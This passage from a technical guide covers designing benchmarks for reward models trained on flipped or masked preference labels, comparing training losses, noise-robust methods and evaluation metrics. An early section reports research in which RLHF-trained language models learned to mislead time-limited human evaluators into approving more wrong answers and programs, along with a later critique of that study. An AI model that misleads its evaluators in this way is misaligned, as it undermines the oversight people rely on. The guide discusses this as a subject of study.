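*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) measured the effect on the reward model itself. The same annotators labelled three sets of pairs. For the first set, they saw only the conversation and the two responses. For the second, they also had guidance, including the task type and the qualities to look for. For the third, they had the guidance and could also use search engines and advanced language models. All three sets of labels improved the starting reward model. The gain was 1.1 points with the guidance alone and 3.2 points with the tools added. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had scored within 0.6 points of each other, so the advantage of the tools is unlikely to come from easier pairs. But it may reflect the language models' opinions as well as facts the annotators looked up.

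Time limits can also keep labellers from seeing all the facts. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave 35 people three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens. Another ten, all students with programming experience, had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. The researchers checked the verdicts about passages against answers from people without a time limit, and the verdicts about programs against a full set of tests.

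Before RLHF, the evaluators were wrong about 41% to 43% of the answers and 31% of the programs. After RLHF, they were wrong about 48% to 59% of the answers and 46% of the programs. The top of the range for answers is worse than chance. On programming questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators approved 29.6% of the wrong outputs before RLHF and 47.9% afterwards.

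These figures suggest that reversing 20% of labels is not an extreme setting. However, they don't isolate the effect of the time limit, because no comparable group judged the same outputs without one. The information available to the reward model could also explain the rise after RLHF.

### Writing a full view and a masked view

The builder writes two versions of each item. The full view contains everything needed to judge the responses, and the masked view leaves out one named fact. A human or simulated labeller judges both views. The label from the full view is the correct answer, and the label from the masked view goes into the training data for the hidden-facts condition.

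| What the mask hides | What the full view contains | What can look better than it is |
|---|---|---|
| A test result | A program and the output of its tests | A tidy program that fails on unusual input |
| A source | An answer and the page it cites | A confident answer with an invented quotation |
| The end of a long answer | The whole answer | An answer that starts well and then contradicts itself |

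Hiding the end of an answer imitates a reader who stops early, whereas B-Pref's short-memory teacher gives less weight to the beginning. Missing prompt context, covered in the previous section, is a different fault because even someone who carefully reads the whole item lacks the fact needed to choose between the responses.

One response must not reveal what the mask hides about the other. If both answers in the opening example recommended the same plan, anyone who read about the fee in one would know it applied to the other. When the labellers are people, each person should judge the masked view first, since they can't forget a hidden fact, such as a test result, after seeing it. Using different people for the masked and full views avoids pressure to stay consistent, but it makes the effect of the mask hard to separate from differences in taste.

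In the running example, the full view includes a data sheet about the products. The masked view keeps only the prices, so the labeller can still check whether a recommendation fits the budget but not whether the other claims are true. The simulated labeller assumes both responses are equally likely to have their facts right, so the 8 points for correct facts cancel out and the labeller picks the response with more of the remaining 7 points.

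Suppose one response has only its facts right, for 8 points, and the other has everything right except its facts, for 7. The labeller picks the first with the data sheet but the second without it, because the second then leads by 7 points to 0. At leads of one, three and seven points, the mask reverses the label if and only if just one response has its facts right. At a lead of 15 points, the better response also wins on everything the labeller can see, so the mask doesn't change the label.

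The builder can therefore set the number of reversals while writing the pairs. The three narrower leads account for 12 of the training pool's 16 groups. If 66 or 67 pairs in each of these 12 groups differ in whether the facts are right, the mask reverses 800 labels, or 20% of the pool. The test core should have 48 pairs that differ in this way, 16 at each of the three narrower leads.

Unlike the uniform flips, these 800 labels fit a simple rule. A reward model that ignores the facts and adds up the other attributes can match all 4,000 masked labels. That model gets the 48 pairs in the test core wrong and scores 80%. A larger training pool would not help, because its labels would follow the same wrong rule.

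### What the reward model may see

The hidden-facts condition should withhold the data sheet only from the labeller. The reward model should receive it in every condition, in both training and testing. Without the sheet, the model could not determine which claims are true, and even the baseline, trained on error-free labels, would probably score about 80% by relying on the visible attributes. The model trained on masked labels would score about the same, so the hidden-facts condition would appear harmless even though both models had failed on the same pairs.

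This can easily go wrong, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). In the question-answering task, the reward models saw the question, the two possible answers and the chatbot's argument, but not the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The code also shortened the chatbot's copy of the passage to fewer than 500 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to settle the question.

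When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50%. When they used the newer model but shortened the passages as before, accuracy again hardly rose above chance, so most of the gain came from the restored text. They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not rerun the human evaluations, so their results don't refute the finding that people approved more wrong answers after RLHF. The results do make it doubtful that ordinary RLHF would produce such a large effect.

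A builder can catch this problem by checking the baseline model's accuracy on the 48 pairs where the facts decide which answer is better. If accuracy is low, either the data sheet isn't reaching the model or the model can't use it, and the masked condition can't measure anything. The same check matters when the mask hides the end of an answer, because the software may truncate long inputs before they reach the reward model.

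### Two controls

One control uses a mask that hides only irrelevant facts. In the running example, it could hide the phones' colours, which neither response mentions. The simulated labeller should give exactly the same labels as with the full view, and any change means the program has a bug. People will change some of their choices anyway, as the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did, so with human labellers the effect of a mask is the share of choices it reverses minus the share reversed with the irrelevant mask.

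The other control adds pairs in which mentioning the defect makes a response better. Suppose a warning about a real fee lets the user avoid a third of the cost, which raises the open answer from 2 points to 3. A false warning may discourage the user from following a good plan, which lowers an answer from 5 points to 4. The labeller with the masked view believes every warning and still assumes a 20% chance of a fee when a response mentions none.

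| Pair | True value, warning and silent | Value in the masked view | Choice with full view | Choice with masked view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both plans have a fee, and the warning doesn't help | 2 and 2 | 2 and 4.4 | Either, 50% | Silent, 92% |
| Both plans have a fee, and the warning helps | 3 and 2 | 3 and 4.4 | Warning, 73% | Silent, 80% |
| Neither plan has a fee, and the warning is false | 4 and 5 | 3 and 4.4 | Silent, 73% | Silent, 80% |

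The second and third rows look the same to labellers with the masked view, so collecting more of their labels won't help distinguish a useful warning from a false one. The test set needs both kinds of pair. A reward model that penalises every warning gets only the third row right, and one that rewards every warning gets only the second. To get both right, a model has to check the warning against the data sheet. Thirty pairs of each kind, scored separately from the 240 in the test core, would be enough to detect either shortcut.

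## Choosing the training methods to compare

The builder of a new benchmark should first run it on methods whose results are easy to predict. If a scorer that only counts words gets 60% of the test core right, or a model trained on error-free labels does no better than guessing, there is a mistake in the pairs or the code.

### Floors and ceilings

The simplest floor is an untrained reward model, made by giving the base language model a final layer of random numbers. It should get about half of the test core right. A single random layer may give higher scores to long answers or bullet points, so the builder should average the results from about ten random layers. A scorer that returns only the length of a response gives a stricter check. In the running example, it must get exactly 120 of the 240 pairs right, and any other score means the balancing went wrong.

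Even a trained model can score below 50% on an unbalanced test. Duan and colleagues tested an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted. The model got 33.6% of these pairs right, and its rewards correlated with length at 0.488.

The reference is the plain Bradley-Terry loss on each set of faulty labels, and three more runs provide upper reference points. The baseline model shows what a method would achieve by correcting all 800 wrong labels. The plain loss on only the 3,200 correct labels shows what a perfect filter would achieve. The last run uses all 4,000 labels and a loss set to the true flip rate. No method could use a more accurate overall error rate, but one that also identifies which labels are wrong may score higher.

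### Three losses for the same labels

Write m for the reward of the response that the label favours minus the reward of the other one. The plain loss is

−ln σ(m)

Label smoothing at rate s counts each label as a partial vote for the other response:

−(1 − s) ln σ(m) − s ln σ(−m)

The loss corrected for a known flip rate e subtracts that partial vote and rescales the result:

[−(1 − e) ln σ(m) + e ln σ(−m)] / (1 − 2e)

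Averaged over random flips, the corrected loss equals the plain loss on the unflipped labels. Suppose that 90% of people prefer response A and that uniform flips then reverse 20% of the labels. By the flip formula, A wins 74% of the labels. With unlimited data, the three losses learn the following:

| Loss | Calculation | Probability learned for A | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
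| Smoothed at 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.74 | 0.644 | 0.59 |
| Corrected for 0.2 | (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 | 0.90 | 2.20 |

Only the correction recovers the original preference. Smoothing moves the target further from it, just as a second round of 20% flips would. But all three losses rank A first, so if the model is flexible enough to match the labels, any difference in their accuracy must come from having too little data.

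With little data, it matters how strongly each loss pushes on a single label. The push on the margin m is 1 − σ(m) for the plain loss, 0.8 − σ(m) for smoothing and 1.33 − σ(m) for the correction. Smoothing stops pushing at a margin of 1.39 and pulls larger margins back, while the correction always pushes with a strength of at least 0.33. A large language model can memorise 4,000 labels, and the correction then keeps widening the margins on the 800 wrong ones. Smoothing could therefore give better accuracy on a small pool, even though it ends up further from the truth on a large one.

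This is worse in the running example, because the correction is meant to recover the error-free probability of 1, which no finite margin can produce. The builder should check the code for the corrected loss on the additional run in which the clean labels are random draws. With enough data, the log-odds learned in that run should approach those of the labels before the flips.

The correction also depends on the flip rate it is given. In the example with 90% support for A, setting the rate to 0.10 gives log-odds of 1.39, and setting it to 0.25 gives 3.89. At 0.30 the formula requires a probability of 1.1, so the margin grows without limit, which makes it safer to underestimate the flip rate than to overestimate it.

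Published results mostly fit this account. Duan and colleagues compared smoothed and plain losses without adding noise, using two base models and two amounts of data. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source differed by at most 0.6 points. On RewardBench, smoothing raised the score by 0.9 to 2.4 points in three comparisons and lowered it by 3.4 in the fourth, so its effect on unfamiliar pairs is hard to predict.

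Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) tested the losses with added label flips in *Two Minds Better Than One*. They trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and Skywork-Reward, a more carefully filtered dataset. The table averages five scores, two on held-out pairs from the training datasets and three on RewardBench.

| Loss | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
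| Plain | 72.6 | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| Smoothed | 72.6 | 69.9 | 61.9 |
| Corrected | 74.1 | 70.0 | 62.3 |

Smoothing and correction each gained about two points at 20% label noise and nothing at 40%. The plain average at 40% is slightly doubtful. The paper lists the same RewardBench scores, to two decimal places, for the model trained on UltraFeedback and the model trained on unflipped HH-RLHF labels, which looks like a copying error.

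The effect of flipped labels also depends heavily on the dataset. With 40% of labels flipped, the plain model's RewardBench score fell from 83.9 to 60.6 when it was trained on Skywork-Reward, but only from 66.5 to 64.4 on HH-RLHF. Errors already in HH-RLHF probably hide much of the damage.

### Dropping suspect pairs

The main proposal in *Two Minds Better Than One* is collaborative reward modelling (CRM), which trains two reward models side by side.

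1. At the start of each pass over the data, one of the models computes the margin of every labelled pair, and the program sorts the pairs from the largest margin to the smallest.
2. The program takes a batch of pairs in that order, and both models compute the plain loss on each pair.
3. Each model selects the pairs with the lowest losses. The researchers dropped 20% of each batch at flip rates of zero and 20%, and 30% at a flip rate of 40%.
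4. Each model trains on the pairs that the other one selected.
5. After training, the researchers keep whichever model does better on held-out pairs.

The exchange in step 4 is meant to stop a model from reinforcing its own errors. A model that selected its own training pairs would keep the labels that matched its mistakes and discard the ones that could correct them.

CRM averaged 76.9, 74.2 and 68.2 on the tests in the table above. It led the plain loss by 4.3 points without added flips and by 5.4 points at 40%, so most of its advantage doesn't depend on the added noise. The ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, support this. At 40% flips on HH-RLHF, the plain model scored 64.4 on RewardBench and CRM scored 74.4. A single model that sorted its pairs but dropped none scored 71.5, so sorting alone provided 7.1 of the 9.9 points gained. Without added flips, sorting alone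 added 7.2 points.

The paper's headline gain of 9.9 points depends heavily on reasoning questions. CRM raised accuracy on these from 72.5% to 86.2%, but lowered it from 44.1% to 34.9% on the harder chat questions and from 71.2% to 68.9% on safety. If the four sections of RewardBench count equally, the gain shrinks to 1.5 points. Even the model trained on random ratings in *Beyond Binary Preferences* did well on reasoning questions, so a gain there is weak evidence of better judgement.

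Sorting and dropping also work against each other in principle. Suppose CRM sorted the running example's pool perfectly, so that all 800 wrong labels came last. Dropping a fifth of every batch would then remove 160 wrong labels and 640 correct ones. In practice, the first sort comes from models that have learned almost nothing, and removing the sorting step lowered the scores by 2.1 to 2.6 points. A benchmark with known flips can test for this conflict by counting how many of the dropped labels were wrong. The researchers ran a similar check on Skywork-Reward with 40% flips. Of the 40% of pairs with the highest losses, 83% had flipped labels under CRM, compared with 78% under the plain loss.

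These results come from the team that designed CRM. Pan and colleagues ran the closest outside test, which included Co-Teaching, an older method in which two networks exchange low-loss examples without sorting them. They flipped 20% of the labels in three datasets and measured the average squared error on unflipped labels.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
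| Loss correction | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
| Co-Teaching | 0.080 | 0.116 | 0.082 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Exchanging examples helped, but no more than correcting the loss did. SelectiveRM, their own method, looks for labels that disagree with what the model predicts for similar responses. A frozen language model first turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts lie close together. The program then computes the cost of matching every label i with every prediction j:

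cost = squared distance between embeddings i and j + loss between label i and prediction j

Next it matches a fixed share of the labels with predictions so that the total mismatch is as small as possible, a calculation known as partial optimal transport. With an estimated flip rate of 20%, it matches 80% of the labels. A label that contradicts the predictions for all similar responses would add a lot to that total, so it tends to stay unmatched and have no influence on that training step.

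Pan and colleagues took their embeddings from an existing reward model. That model had already learned from other preference data, so the embeddings may have separated good responses from bad ones before training began. Each label also marked a single response as good or bad, so the builder would have to adapt SelectiveRM to pairs to include it in the running example, for instance by using the difference between the two responses' embeddings. The builder should also give the same embeddings to the other methods.

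### A reward model that writes out its judgement

A generative reward model writes an assessment in words and ends with a score. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) trains one from ordinary preference pairs. The model first learns from example assessments. Then, for each response in a pair, it writes general and prompt-specific criteria and judges the response several times.

A judgement gets a reward if it scores the chosen response above the rejected response's average, or the rejected response below the chosen response's average. The reward is 1.2 if the score differs from that average by up to 2 points, and 1.4 if it differs by more. Suppose the chosen response gets scores of 8, 7 and 6, and the rejected one gets 7, 6 and 5. The averages are 7 and 6. The judgements that gave the chosen response 8 and 7 and the rejected response 6 and 5 get 1.2 each, and the other two get nothing.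 Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded kinds of judgement more likely.

Jian and colleagues retrained PaTaRM and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on randomly flipped labels and tested both on RewardBench. When 10% to 20% of the labels were flipped, PaTaRM's best score during training was higher than without flips, while the ordinary model's best score fell. At 50%, the ordinary model dropped to chance, but PaTaRM recovered after an initial fall. They suggest that mild noise stops PaTaRM from relying on shortcuts.

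Labels flipped at a rate of 50% carry no information, so the recovery has to come from the model's earlier training. Qwen3-8B, one of the two base models, scored 78.1 on RewardBench before reward training, and PaTaRM raised the score to 84.3. An ordinary reward model, which starts near 50, reached 86.3 with the same data. A benchmark therefore needs a separate baseline for generative models, measured on the same base model with the same instructions before reward training.

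Prior ability is only part of the explanation, since a generative model that compared the two responses directly still collapsed at 50%. The reward formula may be another part. If a flipped label marks the clearly worse response as chosen, all of that response's scores may fall below the other response's average. No judgement then earns a reward, so the training algorithm, which reinforces judgements that do better than others in their group, has nothing to reinforce. The plain loss, by contrast, pushes the model hardest to fit such a label. As with CRM, these results come from the method's own designers, so a small benchmark that repeats the comparison with a proper floor would be useful in itself.

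### Predicting where each method fails

The builder should write down in advance which injected condition ought to defeat each method.

| Method | Should cope with | Should fail on | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss corrected for 20% flips | Uniform flips | Two groups | It treats a real minority as error |
| Perfect filter | Uniform flips | Hidden facts | The remaining pairs don't show that facts matter most |
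| CRM | Uniform flips | Hidden facts | One wrong rule fits every label |
| SelectiveRM | Uniform flips | Hidden facts | Similar responses carry the same mistake |
| PaTaRM | Flips on clear-cut pairs | Hidden facts | Criteria that ignore the facts earn rewards |

In the two-group condition, 60% of the labels on a contested pair favour the majority's choice. A model trained with the plain loss learns the correct probability, 0.60. The correction changes this to (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.67. The ranking still follows the majority, so the error appears in the probabilities but not in pairwise accuracy. CRM could distort the probabilities more by dropping most of the minority's labels, which have high losses. Its accuracy when scored against the majority's choices might then rise while its probabilities for those choices on contested pairs moved towards 1.

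When labels flip only among close pairs, the true flip rate is 40% for those pairs and zero for the rest, so the average rate of 20% is wrong for every pair. The corrected loss used as the ceiling should therefore receive the rate for each level of closeness.

Hidden facts are a harder test. Once CRM's two models have both learned to ignore the facts, no label has a high loss and neither model can correct the other. Pan and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for SelectiveRM, which may struggle when errors resemble a systematic pattern. Even a perfect filter helps little, because the 800 wrong labels are on the only pairs where the facts favour one response and the other attributes favour its rival. Removing those labels also removes every example of that conflict.

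The prediction for PaTaRM is less certain. Its base model may check claims against the data sheet without training. But it has no information that correct facts outweigh everything else combined, so its scores for the two responses will often overlap on these pairs. Training on the masked labels can then lead it to write criteria about budget and explanation instead. If any filtering method scores far above 80% in this condition, the builder should check whether correct labels have leaked into its training or tuning.

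### Fair terms

Every method needs tuning data, and the tuning labels should usually contain the same fault as the training labels. The running example can use 400 additional pairs, 80 of them with changed labels, whose prompts appear in neither the training pool nor the test core. Under uniform flips, a true gap of 10 points between two settings shrinks to about 6 on these pairs, so tuning still works, but less reliably. Under hidden facts, a model that follows the true rule scores 80% on the tuning pairs, while one that ignores the facts scores 100%. Tuning then selects the worse model, as it would for a developer who had bought those labels.

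Some methods use a few clean labels. *Two Minds Better Than One* suggests relabelling a random 5% of the data to estimate the flip rate, which would be 200 pairs here. If CRM gets those labels, every other method must get them too, and the plain-loss model may train on them. With 200 pairs, the estimate of a 20% flip rate could easily fall anywhere between 14% and 26%. Only the ceiling runs may use the exact rate.

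Each method also has to be allowed the same number of settings to try, for example 12. At 40% flips, CRM's RewardBench score on HH-RLHF ranged from 69.8 to 74.4 depending on the share of pairs it dropped, so a method with an extra setting to tune has more chances of a lucky result. CRM also trains two models and keeps the better one, so the plain loss should get either the same choice between two runs or a larger model that uses the same amount of computation. *Two Minds Better Than One* compares CRM with a larger plain-loss model, without added flips. Two 3-billion-parameter models trained with CRM took 2.6 times as much computation as one ordinary model of that size and scored 77.2, while a 7-billion-parameter model with the plain loss took 2.3 times as much and scored 73.0.

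All methods should use the same stopping rule, such as training for at most three passes and keeping the checkpoint that scores best on the tuning pairs. The builder then scores only that checkpoint on the test core. Comparing the highest test scores reached during training, as Jian and colleagues did, favours methods whose scores fluctuate. If ten checkpoints each had a true accuracy of 80% and their errors on 240 pairs were independent, the best would score about 84% on average. Neighbouring checkpoints tend to miss the same pairs, so the real inflation is smaller, but it could still exceed the two points that smoothing or correction gained when 20% of labels were flipped.

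## Metrics that separate robust from brittle reward models

In Wu's label-flipping experiment, reversing 10% of the training labels lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points but changed its choice on 11% of the test pairs, so the model looks robust or brittle depending on the metric. A benchmark therefore needs several metrics, and its builder needs to know what value each would take for a model that learned perfectly from the faulty labels.

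### Small losses and many changed choices

Wu trained reward models on the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF after reversing a random 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the labels. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels. The base models were DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). Wu trained each for one pass over the data with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, using five random seeds per condition for DeBERTa and three for Gemma. The table gives DeBERTa's results.

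| Labels reversed | Accuracy lost, in points | Choices changed | Share of above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11.3% | 95% |
| 20% | 2.5 | – | 86% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20.4% | 74% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 43.7% | 0% |

The last column is calculated from the second. With 50% of labels flipped, accuracy should be about 50%, so a loss of 17.4 points implies that the model trained on the original labels got about 67% right. That model could lose only about 17 points before reaching chance, and flipping 30% of the labels removed a quarter of them.

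Accuracy fell by 0.9 points while 11.3% of choices changed, so about 6.1% of the pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Many of those pairs were probably close calls or had wrong test labels.

Shen and colleagues reported much the same pattern in 2024 and called it noise invariance. Their reward models, which had 350 million to 7 billion parameters, kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy when 30% of the preference labels were flipped. But random guessing, which is right half the time, would keep 75% of a best accuracy of 67%. Llama2-7B kept the least, 78.9%, on HH-RLHF. If its best accuracy was also about 67%, it fell to about 53%, and the flips removed most of its advantage over guessing.

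The chat version of the same model kept 92.7% on HH-RLHF. Its developers had already fine-tuned it with RLHF on part of that dataset, so it may have retained some of the correct preferences. Anyone measuring robustness to bad labels should choose a base model that wasn't trained on the clean ones.

Later work on language models trained directly on preference pairs is less encouraging. *When Human Preferences Flip* reports that accuracy dropped sharply for every existing method it tested as the flip rate rose. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), a method called Dr.DPO scored 66.2% on HH-RLHF at the lowest of five random flip rates and 58.8% at the highest, so its margin over chance fell by nearly half. These methods compute the reward from the language model's own probabilities, so their results may not apply to separate reward models.

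### How much margin an ideal learner loses

Wu also tracked the mean margin and summarised its decline by the ED50, the flip rate at which the mean margin falls to half its baseline value. To find it, Wu fitted this curve to the results from each seed:

m(s) = m₀ / (1 + e^(k(s − ED50)))

Here, s is the flip rate, m₀ is the margin with no added flips, and k sets how steeply the curve falls. The ED50 was 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Wu suggests that greater capacity may make a reward model more robust.

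A falling margin isn't always a sign of damage, though. Under the flip formula, uniform flips at rate e move every preference closer to an even split, and a model that learns the flipped labels perfectly must shrink its margins to match. When people are almost evenly split on a pair, the correct margin halves at 25% flips, where 1 − 2e = 0.5. When 90% of people prefer one response, the correct margin is 2.20. Half of that corresponds to a probability of 0.75, which the formula gives when e is about 19%. The clearer the preference, the lower the flip rate that halves its margin, and that rate is never above 25%.

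Wu estimates that 10 to 15% of the HH-RLHF labels were already wrong. If those errors are random and affect at least 10% of the labels for every kind of pair, no response can win more than 90% of the labels for its kind. An ideal learner would then have an ED50 between 19% and 25%.

DeBERTa's margin fell a little faster than that. At 16.3% flips, it had lost 50% of its margin, while an ideal learner would have lost between 33% and 45%. So between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the measured fall is correct calibration to worse labels. The rest could be real damage, or DeBERTa's margins could have been too large to begin with.

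Gemma's margin fell more slowly than an ideal learner's. If its margins were right without added flips, they were too large at 25% added flips, and the higher ED50 would be a sign of overconfidence. Alternatively, training for one pass over the data may have left its original margins too small. Either way, a higher ED50 doesn't by itself make a reward model better. The ED50 estimate is also imprecise because it falls between 30% and 50%, and Wu tested no flip rates in that range.

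In the running example, the ED50 is useful only in the additional run, where the clean labels are random draws. With the ordinary error-free labels, the baseline model's margin has no natural limit, so half of it is an arbitrary target. In the additional run, the true margins at the four levels of closeness average 1.3. By the flip formula, that average falls to 0.61 (47% of its original value) at 20% flips, and the ED50 is about 19%. A builder can compare every measured ED50 with this figure.

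### What best-of-N selection adds

Best-of-N selection depends only on which response scores highest. If bad labels halve every reward, it still picks the same responses, so any drop in the quality of the selected responses must come from changed rankings. This makes it a good complement to the mean margin, which would halve along with the rewards.

Wu used each reward model to choose the best of N responses, then graded the choices with a separate "gold" score, a proxy for true quality. Choosing with the model trained on clean labels raised the gold score by 0.335 over a random pick. Choosing with the model trained with 50% of labels flipped raised it by almost nothing, although that model's own scores for the chosen responses kept rising with N. Those scores would rise for any scorer. If they were random draws from a normal distribution, the best of 4 would average 1.0 standard deviations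 above the mean and the best of 16 would average 1.8.

The result at a 50% flip rate confirms that the test works, since labels without information should give no gain. To compare methods, a builder needs the gains at lower flip rates, which the running example can provide without a gold model. The four attributes combine in 16 ways, worth 0 to 15 points. For each of 20 new prompts, the builder has a language model write one response per combination, 320 in all, with lengths assigned at random and the same kind of contract throughout. A random pick averages 7.5 points, and a perfect reward model always picks the 15-point response. A reward model that ignores only the facts can't separate the 15-point response from the 7-point one, so it averages 11.

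The scale of rewards matters in reinforcement learning because training also penalizes the language model for drifting from its starting point. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty's strength, β. A developer can correct for this by choosing a smaller β, but can't fix a wrong ranking that way. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) compares reward-model losses with 0, 20 and 40% of preference labels flipped, measuring how often the resulting language model beats the one it started from. This measure is closer to what developers care about, but if every method uses the same β, a method can score worse just because its rewards are smaller.

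### Targeted flips and the meaning of "close"

Wu also reversed the preference labels on the 30% of training pairs with the lowest margins in one condition, and on the 30% with the highest margins in another. Reversing the lowest-margin pairs did far more harm. This is surprising if low margins mean close calls, because the labels on close calls carry the least information about quality.

How closeness is measured matters here. Wu defines the margin as the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so it is negative when the model scores the rejected response higher. If Wu selected pairs by this margin, the lowest 30% were largely pairs with negative margins, and many of their labels may have been wrong.

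Wang and colleagues averaged the margins of ten reward models on each pair in HH-RLHF. About 25% of the training pairs had a negative average. In the validation set, GPT-4's preference matched the human label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest averages, 54.4% of pairs with averages near zero, and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. Reversing the labels of the fifth of the training pairs with the lowest averages improved the reward model. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 25% of HH-RLHF pairs with negative model preferences, and a language model trained on the result improved more than one trained on the original labels.

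Given these findings, reversing the 30% of pairs with the lowest signed margins should help, or at least do little harm. If Wu instead ignored the sign and reversed the pairs nearest zero, the harm should still be small, because a model that Wang and colleagues trained only on such pairs did no better than guessing. Reversing the pairs with the highest margins should do the most harm under either definition. A different measure of closeness or a sorting error could explain why Wu found the opposite. Anyone repeating the experiment should publish the margin of every reversed pair.

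Even a clean result wouldn't show which kind of random mistake is worse, because both conditions reversed every label in the targeted part. A model that can recognise those pairs is trained on consistently wrong labels for them, which is bias rather than noise.

The close-pair condition in the running example avoids both problems. It measures closeness by the written-down utility and reverses 40% of the labels at the two closest levels. To answer the question from Wu's experiment, the builder can add a matching condition that reverses 40% of the labels at leads of 7 and 15 points, which also changes 800 labels.

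Clear-cut reversals should be easier to find and repair. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, one setting of their method corrected between 27% and 85% of such reversals, correcting more as the reversals became clearer, and wrongly reversed at most 0.05% of clean labels. But it learned preferences no more accurately than another setting that corrected fewer reversals, so counting repaired labels can't replace measuring the rewards.

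### Accuracy by closeness and by dose

Overall accuracy mixes errors that hardly matter with errors that matter a lot. The builder should calculate it separately at each level of closeness k:

accuracy(k) = number of pairs at level k with a positive margin / number of pairs at level k

Suppose bad labels cause 12 additional errors in the running example's test core, which lowers overall accuracy by 5 percentage points wherever the errors fall. If all 12 are on pairs with a one-point lead, accuracy at that level falls by 20 percentage points and the total loss of utility is 12 × 0.2 = 2.4. If they are all on pairs with a 15-point lead, the loss is 12 × 3.0 = 36. Random flips should cause errors on close pairs first, because those pairs need the most labels to rank correctly.

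Existing benchmarks show a rough version of this pattern. When *Beyond Binary Preferences* replaced 75% of the training ratings with random ones, accuracy on RewardBench fell from 94.1% to 87.2% on ordinary chat questions and from 72.8% to 54.8% on harder ones. The main weakness of the breakdown is its small groups. With 60 pairs at each level, one pair moves the result by 1.7 points, so small differences need a significance test.

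A dose-response curve plots any of these scores against the flip rate. Its slope between two flip rates is

slope = (score at the lower rate − score at the higher rate) / difference between the rates

In Wu's experiment, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 points as the flip rate rose from 0 to 10%, by 1.6 points from 10 to 20%, and by 2.0 points from 20 to 30%. Between 30 and 50%, it fell by about 6.5 points for every 10-point rise in the flip rate. A straight line through all five results would overstate the damage at realistic flip rates and understate it near 50%. The running example's 20% condition gives only one point on this curve, so the builder should add conditions with uniform flips at 10, 30 and 40%.

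A model can also have a flat slope because its score was low to begin with. *Beyond Binary Preferences* reports a score of 41.8% on the hard part of RM-Bench even with clean ratings, and 37.1% with entirely random ones. The drop is small because the starting score was poor, not because the model resists noise. The slope should always appear beside the score on error-free labels.

The curve also applies only to the amount of training data used to produce it. Aouad and colleagues trained on 300,000 labels, a third of them wrong, and found the same scaling trend as without errors, with a slightly looser fit. Their theory predicts this trend under noise only when there are more comparisons than would be needed without noise. Training on a pool of 4,000 pairs could give a much steeper curve.

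### Choices that change without any bad labels

The decision change rate compares a model with the baseline on each of the n test pairs:

decision change rate = number of pairs whose margin has the opposite sign / n

Two models trained on the same clean labels will also disagree on some pairs, because their random starting weights and data order differ. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten reward models under identical conditions and measured how much their margins varied. On a reward scale from 1 to 20, the average variance was 2.37 on RewardBench's chat questions and 0.09 on its reasoning questions. The standard deviations are therefore about 1.5 and 0.3 points, so a one-point margin on a chat question could easily change sign from seed to seed.

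Wu's 11.3% therefore needs to be compared with how often two clean DeBERTa models disagree. If they disagree on 8% of the pairs, the flips account for only about 3 points, but if they disagree on 2%, the flips account for most of the 11.3%. Five clean seeds allow ten such comparisons without more training. A builder should report the average disagreement between clean seeds alongside the average disagreement between clean and noisy seeds.

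The decision change rate doesn't distinguish improvement from damage. In the running example the better response is known, so the builder can separate right-to-wrong changes from wrong-to-right ones. The metric can also mislead when many labels are flipped. Two unrelated guessers should disagree on half of the pairs, but Wu's models trained with 50% of labels flipped disagreed with the models trained on clean labels on only 43.7%. A shared bias toward long responses could explain the gap, and it would make the noisy models look slightly more faithful to the baseline than they are.

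### Scoring the probabilities

Log loss and squared error compare the model's probability p̂ for a response with that response's soft label q:

log loss = −[q ln p̂ + (1 − q) ln(1 − p̂)]

squared error = (p̂ − q)²

The squared error is called the Brier score when q is a single outcome, 0 or 1. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that a model gets the best expected Brier score by giving the true probability. Giving the true probability also gets the best expected log loss.

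Calibration error works differently. The program sorts the predictions into bins, such as 0.5 to 0.6, and compares each bin's average prediction with what happened:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) |average prediction in bin b − observed share in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. If the preferred response always comes first in a preference pair, the observed share is 100% in every bin, and a correct prediction of 0.7 counts as an error. Shen and colleagues therefore enter every pair twice, once in each order, with opposite labels. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, does the same.

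The table applies these metrics to five imaginary models in the additional run of the running example. The soft labels are 0.55, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95 at the four levels of closeness, and a tie counts as half a correct answer.

| Probability given to the better response | Accuracy | Squared error | Log loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
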